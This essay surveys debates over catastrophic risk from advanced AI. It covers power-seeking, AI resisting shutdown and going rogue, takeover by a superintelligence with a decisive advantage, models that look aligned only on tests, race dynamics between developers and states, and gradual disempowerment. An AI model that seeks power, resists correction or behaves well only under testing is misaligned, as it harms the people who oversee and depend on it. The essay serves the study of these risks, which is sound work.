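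Yudkowsky and Soares write that gradient descent makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. If they are right, they hardly need the counting argument, but critics can fairly ask for evidence from systems that resemble advanced AI more closely than human evolution does.

Thorstad makes a related objection with a human example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, most ways of shuffling these values among the four acts would make a crime his favourite, but he is no more likely to commit one than before. His upbringing did not assign values at random, and he thinks reasonably good training would not either. A defender of the argument can answer that humans, unlike new networks, are born with some capacity to care about others.

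### Amodei and the persona picture

A network does get something from humans, however, because it first trains on an enormous amount of human writing. Amodei uses this fact to argue against the default account in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

He first describes the argument he rejects. An AI practises on many tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI either develops a preference for power or learns to reason in ways that lead it to seek power. It then treats the real world as another task and seeks power there too.

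Amodei thinks people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade, and says people who do not build them every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. He objects most to the assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal and treats everything else as a means to it. In his view, a model picks up many humanlike characters, or *personas*, from the text it first trains on, and later training mostly selects among these instead of giving the model a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to do its work, so that it does not have to work out its methods from its goals. On this view, a model with the persona of a conscientious accountant would not take over a data centre to finish a tax return early, any more than a human accountant would.

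*Alignment will happen by default* gives some informal support for this view. It observes that companies have put models under increasing optimisation pressure and that the models have remained "really nice and somewhat naive".

Amodei concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which models develop many strange behaviours for different reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to carry out longer tasks, and some of the persistent ones will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might decide that humans deserve to die for the way they treat animals, or that it is in a video game that it can win only by killing the other players. It might just have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the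 idea of being an evil mastermind. Amodei thinks the overall risk can be serious even if no single story of this kind is likely.

How serious the risk is depends on how many such problems there are and how many developers catch. Amodei thinks training probably creates a vast number of these problems, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. If there were a hundred independent problems, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Amodei is more optimistic because he expects developers to catch most problems through better training, tools for looking inside models and public reporting. This is a prediction about how well developers will do their work, and it does not follow from the persona picture.

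Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model is distinct from the character it plays. Playing a grizzled sea captain does not turn a model into one, they write, and a model that acts friendly need not be kind. They expect an AI to have a complicated mix of drives that nobody chose, rather than a single goal. Their argument requires only that these drives diverge from what people need once the AI has far more options than it had in training. They also warn against drawing confident lessons from today's models, because future systems may rewrite themselves or come from entirely new methods.

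The comparison with the sea captain is not decisive, because a human actor who plays a captain has separate plans and loyalties that continue after the performance, and it is not clear that a model has anything similar. If the persona governs everything the model does, including its long-term planning, then the persona's values are the ones that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows what mechanism produces the friendly behaviour. That is an equally good reason not to be confident in the persona picture or in the claim that something alien lies behind the persona.

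### From unintended goals to power

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if training gives a superintelligence goals that nobody intended, we could still predict something about its methods. It would prefer plans that were more likely to work. It would therefore choose fast plans over slow ones, since less can go wrong in a week than in a century. It would also favor plans that left few decisions to other agents, because people who remain free to make decisions could interfere with almost any plan.

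Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind tend to run together claims of very different strength:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would seek some power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Bostrom (2012) infers that, since things like power would help agents, agents will seek them. Thorstad challenges this inference with the example of money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks. Almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly for fear of failure and partly because most people do not find world domination appealing.

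Several researchers have tried to establish the stronger claims mathematically. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define its power in a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

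*V*\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent could get from *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts so that power reflects only what the agent can still influence. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might care about, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite when the agent is very patient. Power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever one's goals are.

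Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give the agent at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of its two corners. If we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes in every possible order, the best outcome is in the room in four of the six cases, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

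Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the conclusion people draw from it. An agent with more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is better placed to achieve its goals, but its goal might be to save the whales. Their result about shutdown suggests that an AI bent on disempowering humanity would resist being turned off, but not that an AI is likely to have that goal. The claim about taking resources from others would support the conclusion, but it is only a conjecture.

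He also proposes removing the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can move about forever but can never leave. If Dreamland offered ten places to settle and the room still offered two, the best outcome would be in Dreamland in five-sixths of the cases, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, developers can remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. But if a clever agent would realise that all the places in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents will do.

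Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who shows that three constraints on what one may assume about an AI's desires leave very few goals that most agents would share. A superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but disempowering humans might close some options, such as by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Gallow argues that to show that AI systems would seek power in a harmful way, one must assume something more definite about what they want.

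Neither philosopher shows that a superintelligence would be safe, and a defender of the argument can supply the missing assumptions. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about other people. An AI with badly mistaken goals might lack that concern, and if it wanted as many paperclips as possible, it would never have enough resources. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the premise about power depend heavily on the premise about training. If training usually produces strange drives mixed with a fair amount of concern for people, an AI will not seize power merely because power is useful.

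### When taking over would pay

Carlsmith takes the danger of power-seeking seriously but thinks that people have appealed to instrumental convergence too loosely, and he includes some of his own earlier work in this. He asks when it would be rational for an AI to *go rogue*, meaning to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. The AI would have to compare its best plan for doing so with its best alternative. A simple formula captures most of the comparison. The AI goes rogue if:

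*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success if it tries to gain power, and *A* is how much it values that power. *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or hurting people. *F* is how much it minds trying and failing, and *N* is how satisfied it would be if it didn't try.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million. She would have to lie, steal and live abroad under a false identity. With invented figures of 10 for *A*, 4 for *I*, 20 for *F* and 3 for *N*, the left side of the formula comes to −7, which is below *N*, so she stays honest. If she were 99% sure of success, it would come to 5.74, which is above *N*, and she would steal the money even though her character had not changed.

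The classic argument is about an AI in the second situation. Bostrom calls its position a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI that could take over easily would have little need to worry about failure. If it had many ways to take over, it could also choose one that avoided whatever it disliked, so an AI averse to lying might find a way that required no lies. The formula then shrinks to *A* > *N*, and the AI only has to see some advantage in running the world itself. If taking over is difficult, however, the AI could be stopped by its scruples alone, by its contentment with its work, or by the security around it.

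Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if AI improved extremely fast. By the time it arrived, its developers would already have slightly weaker AI systems, which they could use to improve security and watch for signs of trouble, and other companies would have powerful systems too. But these other systems might also be dangerous, because they could join forces with the superintelligence or independently stop obeying people. Carlsmith therefore thinks it will be much harder to avoid a broader vulnerability, in which people remain in control only because they successfully restrict what AI systems can do or because the systems choose not to take over.

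Amodei is not much more confident in human defences than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and work ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Even without bodies, it could control robots and vehicles or pay people to act for it. He also does not expect AI systems to keep each other in check reliably, since companies train them in similar ways and the same flaw might appear in all of them. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether an AI would want to take over, rather than whether it could.

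### Whether it would spare people

A superintelligence that could overpower humanity might still do better by leaving people alive. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, tries to work out when that would be true. He assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc, so it can either trade for it or steal it.

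In the easiest case, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI. It will then trade rather than steal, provided that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Otherwise the threat of punishment is not credible, and the AI steals.

Thompson then supposes that no government can punish it, but that there are several superintelligences, each of which dominates its own territory. If the local one takes everything, people will move what they can to a rival's territory. If it takes only a moderate share, they will stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and *T* what it gets every year by taking a moderate share, where *S* > *T* > *s*. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. Moderation is at least as good for the AI when:

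*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the AI will restrain itself as long as δ is at least about 0.84.

The same condition applies if there is only one superintelligence and people have nowhere to go. In that case *s* is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a population's output will limit what he takes from it.

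Even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might choose to pay. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, leaving the AI almost nothing to steal. A reasonably patient AI would then pay them in advance to produce more.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. He therefore warns that designing AI systems to be short-sighted could backfire. In Carlsmith's analysis, however, short-sightedness makes an AI less likely to seek power. Both could be right if a short-sighted AI were less likely to take over but treated people worse once it had.

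Most of these outcomes would still be existential catastrophes. People living permanently under a superintelligence that taxed them would have lost control of their future, however comfortable they were. Thompson even allows that the AI might enslave people, though it would then feed and educate them if that raised their output. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a takeover would lead to extinction.

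It also depends on people remaining useful. Suppose the AI could get rid of them and use machines to produce just as much zinc at the same cost. Then *s* would be at least as large as *T*, and the AI would gain nothing by restraint, no matter how patient it was. Patience might make things worse, because a patient AI would be more willing to spend years building the machines. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

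Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power and so prefer to leave the zinc to them. But *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that this protects only people whose property is already secure. Comparative advantage explains why the AI would trade with people rather than ignore them, but not why it would leave them the land, energy and metals they were using if it could use these better itself. *We don’t trade with ants*, from AI Impacts, argues that ants can do many things that people can't, and that the main obstacle to trading with them is that we cannot talk to them. An AI could talk to us, but it might eventually be able to do everything we can.

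The AI might also spare people because it cared about them slightly. Humans care a little about all sorts of things, and an AI with vast resources might set aside a tiny share of them for us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems probably do not acquire preferences from every concept they encounter in training. They add that an AI would also have to care about people in the right way, and that few ways of caring would lead it to treat them well. Butterfly collectors, for example, are fond of butterflies but kill them for display.

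### What depends on the builder

Parts of this argument apply to any developer who uses present methods. Training by gradient descent scores outputs the same way at careful and reckless companies, and in both cases the AI's behavior in training is consistent with many goals. Power is useful for most goals, regardless of who built the AI. A system that can run long projects independently will also pursue goals, although a developer under no commercial pressure could more easily settle for one that plans only a short way ahead.

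The gap between the AI's goals and the intended ones may depend much more on conditions. If Amodei is right that developers can find most of the traps in training, a developer with more time will find more of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more testing will mostly improve the AI's behaviour on the tests. The chance of a successful takeover also depends on conditions such as how quickly AI improves, how good the security is and whether the developer has other systems it can trust to monitor the AI. What happened to people afterwards would depend on whether they had anywhere to go and whether the AI still needed their work.

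Defenders of the default account have to show both that present training methods are unreliable no matter who uses them and that the best feasible testing and security would usually fail against a superintelligence.

Some conditions lower the risk in one way and raise it in another. If several developers have systems of similar strength, any one AI is less likely to be able to overpower all the others, and in Thompson's model people would have somewhere to flee. But each developer would also have less time to find out what goals its own system has.

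## The argument that competition makes catastrophe likely

The circumstance account's argument about competition starts from the fact that a developer with close rivals has less time to find out what its own system will do. A developer that stops to test its system can fall behind, and whoever builds the first superintelligence can expect a large prize, such as control of a market or military superiority. No developer can count on the others to wait, so each takes less care than all of them would prefer, and the winner's system is less safe than it could have been.

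Some fisheries used to create the same pressure by closing for the season as soon as the fleet had caught a fixed quota. Crews went out in storms because other boats would catch any fish they left behind. They would all have been safer if the whole fleet had stayed in harbour, but a crew that stayed in alone lost its catch to the others.

The danger of such a competition depends on the size of the prize, how much taking precautions reduces a competitor's chance of winning, and how the competitors feel about one another. Several researchers have modeled these effects mathematically.

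### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions hold it back, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

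The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, which will rarely make up for a lack of ability. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping precautions.

The model also includes the hostility between teams, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so a team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

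Armstrong and colleagues then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. For example, suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

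Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of μ / (*en*), capped at 1, which is total safety. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. Each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

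The teams behave differently if they know more. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks to make up for their weakness. If each also knows the others' capabilities, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and *e* is 1. The weaker team would rather take any chance of success than lose, so it will cut its precautions enough to overtake the leader if it can. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. The weaker team then can't overtake it even with no precautions, and the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

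Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

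Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a higher μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams usually raise the risk. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, a larger field can be safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

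These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team has to build and that total safety removes the danger completely, and both assumptions affect what we can conclude from it about AI.

### A game in which players can hold back

Companies and governments can also decide not to build. Suppose two players each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing costs 1, a catastrophe costs 9, and holding back together is worth 0. If anyone builds, the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the prize and the loss cancel out on average. One player's expected payoffs are then:

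| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This player holds back** | 0 | −1 − 8*p* |
| **This player builds** | 1 − 10*p* | −9*p* |

The values are only illustrative, but they are not especially warlike. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale they correspond to a hostility of 0.2.

If *p* is 5%, building while the rival holds back is worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth 0. If the rival builds, building too is worth −0.45 and holding back is worth −1.4. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −0.45 instead of 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to hold back would not help much, since each player would gain by breaking it.

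If *p* is 20%, building alone is worth −1, so a player who trusts the rival to hold back no longer wants to build, even in secret. But a player who expects the rival to build should still build, because −1.8 is better than −2.6. The rival will take the risk anyway, and it is better to win than to lose. Mutual restraint and mutual building are now both stable, but both players prefer restraint. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt* or *trust dilemma*.

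The change happens at *p* = 0.1, where building alone is worth nothing. The reason to match a rival disappears only at *p* = 1, where no one can win.

When *p* is above 10%, a player should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than (1 − *p*) / (9*p*). This threshold is 63% when *p* is 15%, 44% when *p* is 20% and 11% when *p* is 50%.

The threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 1%. If it were only as bad as winning is good, the risk would have to reach 50%. How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, since a player who builds alone cannot lose to a rival, but it does affect how much the players need to trust each other. If *p* is 20% and a government thinks losing is as bad as extinction,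 it needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that states could cooperate even with imperfect ways to check on each other.

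But they also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. Suppose they also regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. They will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If satellite pictures of Chinese data centres convinced them that the second figure was 5%, they would wait, by the same reasoning.

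*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a weaker one. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think losing control of AI would be bad enough, both pause. If they are closely matched and fear defeat more than losing control, both race. Between these cases, both pause if they trust each other. Sometimes the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, but the weaker state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when the states are less sure that anyone can build a superintelligence.

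### What the players believe

In all these models, the players act on what they believe about the risk. A government that thinks *p* is 5% faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one that thinks it is 20% faces a trust dilemma, even if the technology is the same. If leaders came to accept the default account, a race would be easier to avoid, because the more dangerous they think a superintelligence would be in anyone's hands, the less they expect to gain by building one alone.

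However, both players have to believe that *p* is high enough to justify restraint. Suppose one thinks *p* is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%. The optimist will build whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would prefer that nobody built, but knows that the optimist will, and so builds too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all of them. This problem becomes more likely as the number of actors grows, because one optimist is enough to cause it.

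The game so far also omits a central claim of the circumstance account, that racing itself raises the risk. Let *p* still be the chance of catastrophe if one player builds alone, and let *r* be the higher chance if both build. Building in response to a rival is then worth −9*r*, which is better than holding back only if *r* is less than (1 + 8*p*) / 9.

If *p* is 5%, the limit is about 16%. If a race would raise the risk to 20%, a player who knows that the rival will build should not build. But each player would still prefer to be the only one to build. This is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and crash if neither does.

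If *p* is 20%, the limit is about 29%. Racing could easily push the risk above that even if neither player cut corners. If both finished their systems and each system had an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 36%. Building in response to a rival would then be worth −3.24, compared with −2.6 for holding back. Each player would do better to hold back, whatever the other did, so there would be no dilemma.

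A selfish player may therefore have no reason to race even when others are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, says this is hard to get across because the people involved are so obviously racing. Grace compares it to pointing at a group of champions playing chess and denying that they are in a chess tournament.

This result assumes that a player left to build alone would take its time. If it hurried anyway, perhaps because it feared the other player would change its mind, the other player's restraint would achieve much less.

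### The United States and China

Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to the United States and China, the two countries most likely to compete for superintelligence. They think a race would expose the United States to three risks: China might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the technology.

A race could cause a war partly by speeding up the automation of weapons, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could disagree about who was stronger, and each could enter a war expecting to win. If one country's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly, the other might attack its data centres before the lead became permanent.

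Rendall and colleagues are not sure that a country would attack another over AI. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which was a likely place for a war even without AI.

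Rendall and colleagues think racing would make loss of control more likely in several ways. Developers would have less time for alignment work and would move people and money away from it. The two countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy would prevent outsiders from examining the risks, and programmers might loosen restraints to get results sooner. These are reasonable expectations about how people behave under pressure, but Rendall and colleagues do not estimate how much each effect would add to the risk.

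Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. Those people usually argue that the first country to have one would gain a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, the system would have to improve too quickly for other countries to catch up or intervene, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. But rapid improvement would also leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on earlier versions might fail. If the country that built the system lost control of it, the system would be powerful enough to defeat that country's army too.

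They also describe a dilemma about espionage. The United States would lose much of its lead if China could steal American research, but China would have more reason to attack if it could not. They add that even an obedient superintelligence could give the few people in charge of it enough power to end American democracy.

This argument works against people who expect a decisive advantage from winning the race, but it is weaker against those who want to race for ordinary economic reasons. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the first country to reach superintelligence is unlikely to keep its advantage for long. Chinese developers would probably follow closely, as other countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons. If so, Katzke and Futerman have less reason to expect a loss of control, but there is also less reason to race.

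### Customers and courts

Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines and makers of child car seats compete partly on safety. A company whose AI deletes its customers' files will lose business to more reliable competitors and may also have to pay damages. A developer that wants to win therefore has some reason to be careful.

This answer is good for harms that customers notice and will pay to avoid, but weaker for an existential catastrophe, because most of the people at risk are neither customers nor shareholders. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The company could lose no more than $50 billion, however much harm the catastrophe did to everyone else. The precaution would save it at most $500 million on average, so the company would be better off financially without it.

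The threat of a lawsuit would not change this, since nobody can sue after human extinction. Courts could still help by imposing heavy penalties for smaller accidents with the same causes, if such accidents came first. Customers could help only with faults they can see, and a model that had dangerous goals but behaved well in ordinary use would look safe to them.

### Slowing down with a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can take precautions and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a "healthy lead", some of which it could later use for alignment work. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility between the teams (*e*), up to a maximum of 1, which is total safety. A lead of 0.3 allows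 a safety level of only 0.3 if *e* is 1, but total safety if *e* is 0.3. Reducing hostility can therefore improve safety as much as increasing the lead.

In practice, the American lead is short. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models do about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. American companies also compete with one another. A six-month lead could be plenty if developers already knew how to fix a fault, but it would hardly help if alignment took several generations of researchers, as MIRI thinks it could.

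It is also unclear when a leader would feel safe enough to slow down. Amodei has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed American ones in test after test over the past year, but people keep describing China as catching up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought the United States was six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts". Aschenbrenner would use the same lead to work on safety.

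Racing may not even widen the gap. An article in Lawfare observes that competitors quickly copy advances in AI, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Rendall and colleagues add that a plan like Aschenbrenner's requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

A lead can still make a race safer. Even when two developers are equally determined to win, a year's lead gives the one in front time to pause and work on safety, which a week's lead is too short to allow. But the extra time helps only if the leader uses it that way, and a developer that has raced to get ahead may not want to pause.

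### Whether there is a race

Some critics think the race with China is largely a story told by people who benefit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has worried about such stories for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers how a race, or just talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners or make conflict more likely.

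In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing to build AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that such AI was close, and the government was more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of China to argue against regulation.

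Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives more evidence for this view. China's main plan for AI does not mention superintelligence, and its government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would have to do. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing towards other kinds of progress, and Transformer gives efficiency and wider use as examples.

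China's position may be changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about self-improving systems, and that one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to train itself entirely. The blogger's impression is that these companies take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an explosion in AI capability could threaten human survival. If China's leaders share that fear, they have less reason to want a superintelligence of their own, but the article may not reflect their views.

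The circumstance account does not depend on China racing. Several companies competing in one country could put the same pressure on safety, and their competition would continue even if everyone stopped talking about China. A false belief in a race can also start a real one. In the two-player game with *p* at 20%, a player who wrongly expects the rival to build will build, and the rival then has a reason to do the same. Transformer describes a conference in Shanghai held just as the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

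If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the race between the two countries should be easier to avoid than one based on a real conflict of interests. That would strengthen the circumstance account's claim that better conditions are feasible.

### The premise about the technology

The argument from competition needs the premise that a superintelligence built in haste would probably be catastrophic, because competition alone doesn't threaten anyone's survival, as with two companies making rival chess programs. People usually support this premise with the default account's claims about training and power-seeking. Someone who gives those claims no weight has little reason to expect an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, however fierce the competition.

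The circumstance account is incompatible with parts of the default account, because it assumes that advanced AI is dangerous when handled carelessly but mostly safe when handled carefully.

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that such a team succeeds with probability *m*, so that a team with safety level *s* succeeds with probability *m* × *s*. This multiplies every team's expected payoff by the same number, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. Two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability still both choose 0.5, but the chance that the winning team succeeds falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × *m*.

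If *s* is 0.5, competition raises the risk from 0 to 50% when *m* is 1, but only from 90% to 95% when *m* is 0.1. In general, competition adds *m* × (1 − *s*) to the risk, so it adds the most risk when careful work would nearly always succeed.

Even with *m* at 0.1, though, competition could account for much more than those five percentage points. The teams in this model have to build, while the players in the two-player game can hold back, and at a risk of 90% neither would want to build if it trusted the other to wait. Someone who thinks careful work would fail nine times out of ten can therefore still blame competition for the decision to build.

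## How catastrophe could come from AI systems that obey

In the race models, competition is dangerous because it leads developers to build systems that fail. Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future, or die out, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Similarly, in a traffic jam, every car works and every driver controls their own car, but nobody gets where they want to go.

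### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells several versions of one story. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors share the world and none dominates it.

Software companies start to sell an assistant that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and it soon replaces managers in nearly every industry. Firms that keep human managers are slower and fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and with new factories whose robots can make almost anything. Within a few years this "production web" needs nothing from outside. Most of its firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

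For a while people benefit from this, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their money. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. The firms are also hard to sue, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are working against human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

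Critch then changes the details. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The ending is the same in every version because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of people walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

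In Woodward's terms, the catastrophe is sensitive to competition among the actors but not to who they are. Critch therefore agrees with MIRI that replacing a reckless company with a careful one might achieve little, but expects that reducing the pressure to compete would help a great deal.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so because they have always needed human work and thought, which gives people influence even where nobody has granted it. A dictator can do without votes, for example, but still needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who turn up for work.

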